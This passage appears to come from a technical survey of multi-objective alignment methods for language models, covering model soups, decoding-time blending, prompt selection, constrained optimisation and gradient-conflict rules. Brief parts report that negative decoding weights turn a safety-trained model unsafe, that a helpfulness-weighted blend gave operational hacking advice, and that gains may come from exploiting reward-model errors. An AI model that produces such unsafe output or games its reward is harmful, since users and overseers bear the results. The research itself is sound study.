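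A language model's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two networks trained separately from scratch does not preserve their abilities. But networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model stay close enough together that performance holds up along the straight line between their weights. Earlier researchers had observed this, and Rame and colleagues rely on it. Their two working hypotheses are that each reward, everywhere on the line, is at least the weighted average of the specialists' rewards, and that the points on the line are Pareto-optimal.

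Their experiments mostly supported both. For summaries written by LLaMA-7B, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. The experiments measured the uncovered area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. With only two training runs, the soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, close to MORLHF's 0.340 and 1.186.

Rame and colleagues also prove that the hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and their curvatures share the same axes. "Approximately" can be quite rough, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate with a case that meets those conditions. A model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards are

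$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The specialists sit at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and their average is $(2,0)$. The best point for equal weights is $(2,-0.6)$, because $r_2$ is four times as sensitive to $y$, so the best $y$ is closer to the optimum of $r_2$. The weighted reward is −3.5 at the average and −2.6 at the best point. Changing the averaging coefficients cannot fix this, because the Pareto-optimal points lie on a curve that meets the straight line between the specialists only at its ends. Every average that gives both specialists positive weight is therefore dominated. For example, training on the rewards with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a point that is better than $(2,0)$ on both rewards.

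Xie and colleagues address this by training each model on a mixture of the rewards, so that the models being averaged start closer to the curve. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for one model and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, the two models are at about $(1.8,-0.45)$ and $(2.2,-0.71)$, and their average is $(2,-0.58)$, very near the optimum. With LLaMA-2-7B, the method achieved a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups. It still requires training one model per objective, plus short trial runs to choose the mixture.

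Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, question using the same coefficients for every input. A harmless request and a dangerous one involve different trade-offs, so the best blend of specialists differs too. On a summarisation task, they found that setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable weighted reward. In their method, the specialists are small, frozen add-ons to a shared model, and a *gating network* uses the model's internal state to choose a new blend at every layer. An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of gating networks by mutating and recombining them and keeping those that add the most hypervolume.

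The user's weights are applied only after that training, to select one gating network from a population of 20 (for two objectives) or 40 (for three). When a user asked how to hack a computer network, the gating network selected for full weight on helpfulness gave operational advice, the one for equal weights refused and pointed to legitimate resources on network security, and the one for full weight on safety gave only a refusal.

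On all three tasks, Evolutionary Soups achieved a higher average weighted reward than the other methods that adapt without retraining. It still scored below MORLHF on the assistant task. Kong and colleagues attribute this gap to the frozen specialists, because blending them cannot produce behaviour outside their combined range.

### Multiplying probabilities

Multi-objective decoding (Shi and colleagues) also starts with one specialist per objective but combines their predictions. At each step, it chooses the token with the highest weighted average of the specialists' log-probabilities. Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities, so the combined policy is proportional to $\prod_i\pi_i^{w_i}$.

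This particular combination has a justification that averaging parameters lacks. If each specialist is optimal for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, it has the exact form from the DPO derivation, $\pi_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Multiplying the powers gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\right).$$

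The weights sum to one, so the reference model appears only once. The denominator is the same for every reply, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The result is the optimal policy for the weighted reward, which MODPO and MORLHF are designed to reach by training.

In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$, the reference model gave the full answer with probability 0.8 and the harmlessness specialist gave it with probability 0.35. A helpfulness specialist whose reward is 1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal would answer with probability 0.97. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.97\times0.35}\approx0.58$ for the answer and $\sqrt{0.03\times0.65}\approx0.15$ for the refusal, which rescale to 0.80 and 0.20. These match the reference model's probabilities, as they should, because both replies have a weighted reward of 0.5. Averaging the two specialists' probabilities would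 have given 0.66 for the answer.

If the specialists had different values of $\beta$, the exponent would contain $w_i/\beta_i$, so a specialist trained with a fifth of another's drift penalty would count five times as much at the same weight. If they had different reference models, the product would be optimal relative to a blend of those models.

The drift penalty is essential here, as Shi and colleagues show with four replies. The first scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second has these scores reversed. One of the remaining two scores 0.5 on both objectives, and the other scores 0 on both. Without the penalty, one specialist always gives the first reply and the other always gives the second. Neither specialist's probabilities indicate which remaining reply is the good compromise, so no way of combining them can find it reliably. With the penalty, a specialist's probability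 for every reply reflects that reply's reward, and the product can recover the compromise.

The proof applies to whole replies, while the method works token by token. The results can differ when both specialist models give an opening high probability but favour different continuations. The product over whole replies gives such openings less probability, but a rule based only on next-token probabilities cannot account for the later mismatch. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation.

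In experiments with three objectives and equal weights, decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging. It did slightly worse than MODPO on safety data, and worse than MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humour.

The derivation only requires the weights to sum to one, so they can be negative. With weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96, and more extreme weights produced enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone who has a model trained to be safe can therefore use its probabilities to produce unsafe behaviour.

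Specialists that share a tokenizer can also differ in size and training, though the guarantee then no longer applies. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems, against 41.7% for the coding model alone. With equal weights it solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models alone.

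### Why weighted sums reach every efficient trade-off in theory

If every distribution over replies is allowed, a weighted sum of rewards can reach every efficient trade-off, whichever of these methods applies it.

Any two policies can be combined into a third that tosses a coin for each input and answers as one of the two. With a fair coin, its expected rewards lie halfway between theirs, and a biased coin can give any other point on the line between them. The set of achievable expected rewards is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, there is a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) that has the whole set on one side. If the point is Pareto-optimal, the line can be chosen so that its slope corresponds to non-negative weights, and the point maximises the weighted sum of rewards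 with those weights.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the corresponding result for reinforcement learning and notes that it holds only if policies may be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies sequences of decisions with several long-run costs, adds a result for preferences that are not a weighted sum of the costs. If lowering any one cost is always an improvement, some best policy is Pareto-optimal and mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. With two objectives, it is enough to choose randomly between two deterministic policies, with suitable probabilities.

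The drift penalty can be treated as one more objective. A mixture of two policies never drifts more than the average of the two, so convexity still holds. In the toy example, the penalty also makes the best policy change gradually with the weight on helpfulness. Without it, the best policy always refuses until that weight passes 0.5 and then always answers. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability of answering rises smoothly from 0.35 to 0.97 as the weight goes from 0 to 1. No weight gives a probability below 0.35, so a developer who wanted one would have to lower $\beta$.

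### What changes with real networks

A real network cannot represent every distribution, and the average of two networks' output distributions is generally not the output of a third network of the same size. The set of rewards that single networks can reach therefore need not be convex, and maximising a weighted sum of rewards may miss some of the best single models. An operator could still get the average distribution by choosing between two models at random for each response, but would have to keep both models.

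Kong and colleagues give this as a reason for using an evolutionary algorithm, which compares whole vectors of rewards. The version that used gradients to train its gates on weighted sums did much worse. But those results come from another group's method, and Kong and colleagues also attribute its poor results to noisy data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of convexity.

Training can also miss the theoretical optimum. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models to solve mathematical problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine established ways of combining the objectives. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, conciseness and clarity improved while accuracy fell under nearly every method. On the similar-sized Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives, but the plain weighted sum still reduced accuracy.

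They argue that this happens because a small training step changes each objective in proportion to the covariance between that objective's reward and the combined score, measured over the model's current replies. If the replies with high combined scores are mostly short and clear but wrong, the next step lowers accuracy, even if a policy exists that is better on all three objectives. This covariance can change sign during training, so an objective may improve at first and then decline.

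### Three prompts

For prompts, the convexity argument fails at its first step. A set of candidate prompts is a scatter of separate points, and there is no string halfway between two strings. Suppose three prompts have these average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, since each is worse than C on one objective. But C never has the highest weighted score, whatever the weights. With a weight $w$ on helpfulness, A scores $0.1+0.8w$ and B scores $0.9-0.8w$. These scores average 0.5, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, while C always scores 0.45.

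As in the convexity argument, an operator can still choose at random between A and B for each user. This gives averages of 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than C if the operator cares about totals over millions of conversations. But each user gets either A, which is barely safe, or B, which is barely useful. If the value of a conversation is the lower of its two scores, random choice gives every user 0.1, while C gives 0.45.

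An average score for C can hide the same problem, since C might behave like A on half the inputs and like B on the other half. The operator has to check the scores for individual inputs to detect this.

Rules other than a weighted sum can select C. One is the *Tchebyshev* rule, which Kong and colleagues use alongside weighted sums. It multiplies an option's shortfall from the best attainable score on each objective by that objective's weight, then chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Here the best attainable score is 0.9 on each objective. With equal weights, A and B each have a largest weighted shortfall of $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, while C has $0.5\times0.45=0.225$. C wins for any weight on helpfulness between 0.36 and 0.64. Another approach is to keep every prompt that no other dominates and choose among them later.

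### Minimum levels in place of weights

People may also find it easier to name a minimum level than a weight. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to mean. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective while keeping each of the others above a chosen minimum. It measures each objective by the probability that the policy's reply beats a comparison reply, so a minimum of 0.6 on safety means annotators should find the policy's reply safer at least 60% of the time.

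To solve this problem, MOPO gives each floor a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which rises while the policy is below the floor and falls when the policy has room to spare. For fixed multipliers, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,q_k(y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $p(y)$ and $q_k(y)$ are the reply's chances of winning on the primary objective and on objective $k$, and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. This is a weighted sum again. A single floor with a multiplier of 1.5, for instance, corresponds to weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The user states the floor, and the algorithm finds the weights that satisfy it.

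Estimates from a limited dataset can make a policy look safer than it is, so MOPO applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate. Agnihotri and colleagues report that the resulting models, with up to 7 billion parameters, Pareto-dominate their baselines. However, Agnihotri warns of a known risk in this approach: methods based on multipliers often enforce their constraints weakly or oscillate (*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, doctoral thesis with a chapter on MOPO, December 2025).

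Prompt search can enforce floors, but not through multipliers. An operator who wants the most helpful prompt with a harmlessness of at least 0.4 can rule out A and choose C over B. No multiplier would select C, because every multiplier is equivalent to some pair of weights, and no weights select C. The operator could also meet the floor on average by using A for 62.5% of users and B for the rest, which would raise average helpfulness to 0.6. But most users would then talk to an assistant with a harmlessness of 0.1, which a safety floor is usually meant to prevent.

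### Averaging what two prompts produce

There is one way to put weights on prompts after all. Two prompts cannot be averaged as strings, but each of them makes the model assign probabilities to the next token, and those are numbers. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, built a method on this that changes no parameters. For each objective $i$ it uses an expert prompt $z_i^+$, meant to produce replies with a high reward, and an adversarial prompt $z_i^-$, meant to produce replies with a low one. The next token then has a probability proportional to

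$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z_i^+,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,z_i^-,y_{<t})}.$$

A token scores highly if it is much more likely under the expert prompt than under the adversarial prompt. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a bizarre token could score highly with a probability of one in a million under the expert prompt and one in a billion under the adversarial prompt. To prevent this, the method excludes any token whose probability under the expert prompt is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

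The formula adds ratios, whereas multi-objective decoding multiplies powers of them, so the two can rank compromises differently. Suppose one token has ratios of 4 and 0.25 for two objectives, a second has 0.25 and 4, and a third, the compromise, has 1.5 for both. With equal weights, adding gives 2.125 for each of the first two tokens and 1.5 for the compromise, which ranks last. Multiplying square roots gives 1, 1 and 1.5, so the compromise ranks first. A sum of ratios therefore favours tokens that are excellent on one objective, much as a weighted sum favours prompts A and B.

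Multiplying powers of the prompted distributions would not give the full guarantee of multi-objective decoding either. Any distribution is optimal for the reward implied by its log-ratio to the reference model, so the product would be optimal for a weighted sum of the rewards that the prompts imply. Preference training aims to make a model's implied reward match the helpfulness or harmlessness that the user cares about, but nothing ensures this match for a prompt.

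Fu and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. When they targeted one objective at a time on Anthropic's data, Phi-2's helpfulness score rose from 1.43 to 1.76 and its harmlessness score from −0.53 to −0.20. Varying the weights produced a front of trade-offs, where the original model gave only a single point. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and Llama-2-7B's harmlessness did not improve on a second dataset. The adversarial prompts mattered, because a version that averaged only the expert prompts' probabilities had a front entirely inside the full method's.

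The method needs more than black-box access. With two objectives, it runs the model on four prompts for every token, reads the probabilities of the whole vocabulary each time, and then chooses the token itself. It also does not produce a prompt that someone could copy into another system, because the blend exists only while the four runs continue side by side.

The weights also play no part in finding the prompts, and are applied only after a black-box search has produced prompts for each objective separately. The search samples replies to a question and scores them with a reward model. It then shows a language model the best replies as examples for producing better ones, and the worst replies as examples for producing worse ones. After about three rounds of this, the range of rewards stops widening. A language model then reads the questions with the widest range, along with their best and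 worst replies, and writes one instruction to encourage replies like the best and another to encourage replies like the worst.

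## When the gradients of two objectives conflict

The methods so far fix the objectives' weights in advance and do not adjust for how each training step affects the individual objectives. Other methods compute a separate gradient for each objective, compare the gradients' directions, and change the step if helping one objective would hurt another. This is possible with DPO loss weighting, which has one loss per objective, but not with MODPO as it stands, because MODPO includes the other objectives in the margin and computes a single gradient.

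### An example with two parameters

Write $g_i$ for the direction in parameter space in which objective $i$ improves fastest. For a loss, this is the gradient with its sign reversed. If training moves the parameters by a small step $\eta d$, objective $i$ improves by about $\eta\langle g_i,d\rangle$. The angle brackets denote the *inner product*, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive inner product means that the step helps the objective, and a negative one means that it does harm. Two objectives conflict when

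$$\langle g_1,g_2\rangle<0,$$

so that the best step for either one makes the other worse. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, state the same condition as a negative cosine of the angle between the gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is $(1,0)$ for helpfulness and $(-2,1)$ for harmlessness. The gradients conflict because their inner product, −2, is negative. Their sum is $(-1,1)$, which has an inner product of 3 with the harmlessness gradient and −1 with the helpfulness gradient. A small step along the sum makes the model more harmless and less helpful, because the harmlessness gradient is more than twice as long and dominates the sum.

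Some other weights would improve both objectives. With a weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, helpfulness changes by $3w-2$ and harmlessness by $5-7w$. Both changes are positive only if $w$ lies between about 0.667 and 0.714. A developer who fixes the weights before training would have to choose $w$ from this narrow range, which shifts whenever the gradients change.

A harmful step is not necessarily a mistake. If the developer's goal is to maximise the sum, $(-1,1)$ is the direction of steepest ascent, even though it reduces helpfulness. Yu and colleagues accept this, but argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. The estimate $\eta\langle g_i,d\rangle$ then overstates the dominant objective's gain and understates the other's loss, and training can stall.

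### Three rules for choosing the step

The method of Yu and colleagues, PCGrad, removes from each vector the part that opposes the other. When two objectives conflict, the update is

$$d=\left(g_1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2\right)+\left(g_2-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1\right),$$

where $\|g\|$ is the length of $g$. In the example, the helpfulness vector becomes $(0.2,0.4)$ and the harmlessness vector becomes $(0,1)$. Their sum, $(0.2,1.4)$, helps both objectives. If there is no conflict, PCGrad leaves both vectors alone and adds them.

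The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) is older. It takes the shortest weighted average of the vectors:

$$d=\sum_i c_i g_i,\qquad c=\arg\min_{c_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i c_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i c_i g_i\Big\|.$$

For two conflicting objectives, the coefficient $c_1$ is $(\|g_2\|^2-\langle g_1,g_2\rangle)/\|g_1-g_2\|^2$. Here that is $(5+2)/10=0.7$, which lies inside the window, and the update is $(0.1,0.3)$. It helps both objectives equally, since its inner product with each gradient is 0.1. These inner products are equal because the weighted averages of two vectors form the line segment between their tips, and the shortest average meets that segment at a right angle.

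If the shortest average has length zero, no small step helps every objective, and the point is *Pareto-stationary*. MGDA stops at any such point it reaches, so the user cannot choose the trade-off. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced a rule called CAGrad to deal with this. It starts from the average direction $g_0$ and looks nearby for the step whose smallest improvement is largest:

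$$\max_{d}\;\min_i\,\langle g_i,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

With $c=0$, CAGrad is ordinary descent on the average loss, and for very large $c$ it approaches MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point of the average loss for any $c$ below 1, provided the losses are smooth and the step size is small enough. CAGrad reduces harm but does not always remove it. In the example, its direction at $c=0.4$ is about $(-0.22,0.5)$, which still hurts helpfulness, though less than half as much as the average direction $(-0.5,0.5)$.

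| Rule | Update | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $(-1,\,1)$ | −1 | +3 |
| PCGrad | $(0.2,\,1.4)$ | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| MGDA | $(0.1,\,0.3)$ | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.8$ | $(0.07,\,0.5)$ | +0.07 | +0.37 |

These rules use the lengths, inner products, projections and weighted sums of gradients. With two objectives, every update in the table is a weighted sum of the two original gradients, with weights that depend only on their lengths and inner product. Unlike a fixed weighting, the rules recompute the weights at every step, which requires the gradients themselves and therefore white-box access.

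### RACO: conflict handling for preference pairs

In February 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, applied CAGrad to DPO losses. Their method, RACO, needs comparisons for every objective but no reward models. At each step it computes one DPO gradient per objective and combines them with the user's weights $w_i$ into $g_0$. It then solves the CAGrad problem, which yields a correction, a mix of the objectives' gradients with coefficients $p_i$. Before adding the correction, RACO clips each coefficient to the user's weight:

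$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|},\qquad \tilde g=\sum_i\min(p_i,w_i)\,g_i.$$

In CAGrad, the weighted direction $g_0$ already favours the objective with the larger weight, so the correction tends to favour the one the user cares about less. Clipping reduces this effect by capping each of the correction's coefficients at the user's weight for that objective. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.2, so the correction changes from a 30:70 mix to a 60:40 mix. Clipping has no effect when the correction consists of only one gradient, because the formula rescales the correction to a fixed length afterwards.

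Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and a small enough step size, every point to which RACO can converge is a stationary point of the weighted DPO loss, and the squared length of the smallest gradient seen in $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$. Such a point is also Pareto-stationary, because the user's weights combine the gradients to zero. Plain loss weighting moves toward the same kind of point, so this result does not guarantee that RACO reaches a better one, and any advantage has to come from how it gets there. They also prove that, for two objectives, clipping never makes the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss per step smaller, and makes it larger whenever clipping changes the direction of the correction.

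The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with human judgements of quality and a rule that the shorter summary wins on conciseness. In 60% of the 92,858 examples, the better summary was the longer one. In such a pair, the winner under one objective is the loser under the other, so the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A step can therefore improve both objectives only through differences between pairs.

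With Qwen3-4B and unequal weights, DPO loss weighting and AMoPO (the method of Liu, Ruan and colleagues) generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. With Llama-3.1-8B and a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO improved conciseness as well as quality. RACO had the best Pareto front for both models across five weightings. These scores measure how strongly the models favoured the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. RACO also had the better front in a separate test, which graded newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness.

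On the BeaverTails safety data, GPT-5.1 compared replies from Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B models, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. At equal weights it won five of eight and narrowly lost the rest. Its lowest win rate, 43%, came at a helpfulness weight of 0.2, where the other methods gained harmlessness by giving up much more helpfulness. All the win rates are multiples of 1/166, which suggests a test of about 166 pairs of replies or fewer. With a test of that size, a win rate must be roughly eight points away from 50% to be distinguishable from chance. RACO's bigger wins meet that threshold, but none of its losses do.

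The results are good evidence for using RACO over plain loss weighting when the preference data contradict each other. Chen and colleagues did not run MODPO for comparison. RACO also requires tuning $c$, which they set to 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for Gemma's, and 0.8 for the base models.

### When one gradient is much longer

MGDA can slow down even when the objectives do not really conflict. An objective that has nearly converged has a short gradient, so the shortest weighted average of the gradients lies close to that one. The step becomes tiny even if the other objective is still far from converging.

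Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, divide each gradient by a power $p$ of its length before applying MGDA. They prove that the objectives then improve in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$, whereas ordinary MGDA improves them equally. In the two-parameter example, harmlessness gains about 2.2 times as much as helpfulness with $p=1$ and five times as much with $p=2$. For any two conflicting gradients, $p=2$ gives the same direction as PCGrad.

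They trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning on two sets of helpfulness and harmlessness data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness. Rescaling with $p=1$ raised these to 7.48 and 7.92. On Anthropic's data, the scores rose from 10.90 and 8.22 to 12.56 and 9.82. Their variant for user preferences sums unit-length gradients using the user's weights, which brings back the original problem. In the example, this variant helps both objectives only if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.47 and 0.53.

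*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each objective's gradient $g_i$ by its loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, finds the MGDA coefficients for these scaled gradients, and applies them to the original gradients. An objective with a large remaining loss and a small gradient is probably far from its optimum, so it gets more weight. On a test problem with two parameters and two losses that share a minimum, one of them a steep curved valley, the method reached the minimum in 265 steps. Normalising gradients to unit length took 319 steps, equal weights took 1,201, and standard MGDA stalled in the valley.

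This loses MGDA's guarantee that each update improves every objective. In the earlier example, if the harmlessness loss is twice the helpfulness loss, the coefficients become 0.53 and 0.47, and the update is $(-0.41,0.47)$, which makes the model less helpful. That may be the right choice when harmlessness needs more improvement.

The gains on real models were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with DPO losses for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, and used GPT-4o to compare its replies with the best ones in the dataset. MGDA-Decoupled was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain over the starting model, 2.3 points in net win rate (wins minus losses). It beat equal weights by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on the individual objectives. There was little conflict to resolve. The researchers point out that the four objectives overlap and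 that all four sets of comparisons come from the same replies. They also used a strong drift penalty, which pulls every gradient towards the reference model.

### Balancing gradients that already agree

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) uses PCGrad's projection when two gradients conflict and, unlike PCGrad, reduces the difference in their lengths when they agree. With one setting, for example, lengths of 9 and 1 become 3 and 1. The final direction blends the plain sum of the gradients with this rebalanced sum, with more weight on the rebalanced sum when the gradients agree closely. The update keeps the length of the plain sum.

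Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning for usefulness and harmlessness, and then parts of the rule were removed or replaced. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Rule | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Length balancing, no projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

The gradients never conflicted in training under either PCGrad or the plain sum, so the two methods followed the same procedure and PCGrad's slight lead is noise. Almost all of ORPG's gain came from balancing gradients that already agreed. The reward models that guided the training also graded the replies, so some of the gain may come from exploiting their errors.

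ORPG also has a rule for objectives ranked by priority, which keeps the primary gradient whole and removes only the part of the secondary gradient that opposes it. With helpfulness as the primary objective, the update in the example is $(1,1)$, so helpfulness improves as fast as it would alone, but harmlessness still gets worse. Fang and colleagues applied the rule to mathematics, ranking correctness above brevity. Average accuracy rose by 1.1 points to 66.7%, with 19% fewer tokens per response. Three reinforcement learning baselines produced shorter answers, but their accuracy fell to about 60%. The projection accounts for only part of this gap, since removing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

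Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, describe a similar priority order in a system that picks out and explains terms on shopping pages. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat two reinforcement learning baselines on completeness and accuracy, but this is little evidence about the effect of projection. The printed formula sums the gradients, converts the sum to a new set of axes and converts it back, which leaves the sum unchanged. Only a later step, which limits how far the update can go along each axis, changes it. The system also uses corrected user feedback and smoother rewards, which may explain some of the improvement.

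Dynamic reward weighting goes almost the other way. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, raise an objective's weight when its gradient has a large inner product with the sum of all the gradients:

$$w_i\;\propto\;w_i\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\Big\langle g_i,\sum_k g_k\Big\rangle\right),$$

where $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed. This favours objectives that help the others or still have long gradients. In the two-parameter example the inner products are −1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$, the weight on helpfulness drops from 0.5 to 0.40, so the objective that the sum was already harming loses influence.

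The rule works well when objectives support each other. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three reinforcement learning algorithms. With one of them, GRPO, their method matched the best fixed weighting on accuracy (83.6%), cut the average response from 831 to 650 tokens, and raised the clarity score from 0.948 to 0.980. It reached its Pareto front an average of about six steps sooner, out of roughly 70 training steps. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter responses were less accurate, and the method brought little benefit.

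### Harm without conflicting gradients

All of this assumes that the inner product shows when a step will harm an objective. Lu and Jiang, whose covariance argument came up earlier, found that it often does not. They define *cross-objective interference* as one objective falling from its best test score by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. On mathematics problems, 19 of their 30 runs met this definition, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Yet the cosines between the objectives' gradients stayed mostly at or above zero, so PCGrad would have left most of those steps unchanged. MGDA, which they did test, lost up to 42 percentage points of accuracy from its peak, the largest loss of any method.

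Training on several objectives does seem to reduce accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when accuracy, conciseness and clarity had equal weight. Much of the damage coincided with shorter responses. In a coding task, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and lost most of their content.

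The conciseness reward probably encouraged this. It goes to any response shorter than the running average of all earlier training responses, so the target keeps falling as responses get shorter. Each reduction in length can leave accuracy unchanged until the model starts leaving out the working it needs.

On an instruction-following task, the covariance between an objective's reward and the combined score was a better signal of decline than the cosine. It was negative for helpfulness on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness declined. But it was almost never negative for accuracy in mathematics or coverage in summarisation, and both still fell from their peaks. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the covariance predicts only the next update, while the decline builds up over many.

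COVER, a controller proposed in the same paper, raises an objective's weight while that objective's covariance is below a target. With the highest target tried, final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 35.8% to 43.5%. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and the conciseness score had dropped from 0.959 to 0.859, so a larger fixed weight on accuracy might have achieved some of the same gain. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation.

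### When a weighted sum is good enough

The case for simple weighting predates most of this work. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat complex methods on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. They suggest that many of these methods work partly as regularisation, so a well-regularised baseline has less to gain from them.

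Their experiments did not involve preference training, but several later results agree with them. PCGrad added nothing to the plain sum in the ORPG comparison, and MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights by less than a point per objective on Gemma. On grade-school mathematics, Lu and Jiang found that equal weights raised accuracy and clarity together, and COVER finished within two points of equal weights. Exceptions include the weighted sum's failure on Qwen3-1.7B, described earlier, where accuracy ended 20 points below its peak, and RACO's advantage on the Reddit data, where most of the pairs contradicted each other outright.

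The more elaborate rules also need more computation and memory, because they generally run a separate backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) for each objective and store each result. Li and colleagues saved memory by using only the last layer's gradients, and Lu and colleagues used only the middle layers. Both shortcuts assume that the chosen layers are representative of the whole network. A developer can check beforehand whether the extra computation is likely to help by counting the preference pairs that have opposite winners on the two objectives, and by measuring the gradients' lengths and the cosine between them in a short trial run. If few pairs disagree and the gradients are of similar length, these rules will produce nearly the same steps as a weighted sum.

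## The argument that MODPO does not transfer to prompts, premise by premise

The rules for conflicting gradients add, scale and project vectors, and MODPO itself moves a model's parameters a small step along one. Discrete prompt search has only strings to work with. The argument that MODPO does not carry over to it has four premises:

1. MODPO improves a model by following the derivative of its loss with respect to the model's parameters.
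2. Strings have no such derivative. Nobody can add two prompts, multiply one by 0.01 or move one a small step.
3. The loss requires the trained model's probability for each reply in the data, which black-box access withholds.
4. MODPO aims for the best of all distributions over replies, but a prompt can only produce the distributions that the fixed model gives for some input.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to rule out MODPO's update for any string. Premise 3 depends on how much of the model the searcher can see. Premise 4 limits how good the result can be, but prompt search can still be used for the same goal.

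### What needs a derivative

One objection to premise 1 is that MODPO works with rewards that have no derivative. In Zhou and colleagues' question-answering experiments, a classifier rewarded factual accuracy by giving each part of a sentence +1 if it found no factual error and −1 if it found one. The random-label trick also lets the loss optimise a single arbitrary reward without preference data. The score of a prompt has no derivative either, so one might expect the method to handle prompts too.

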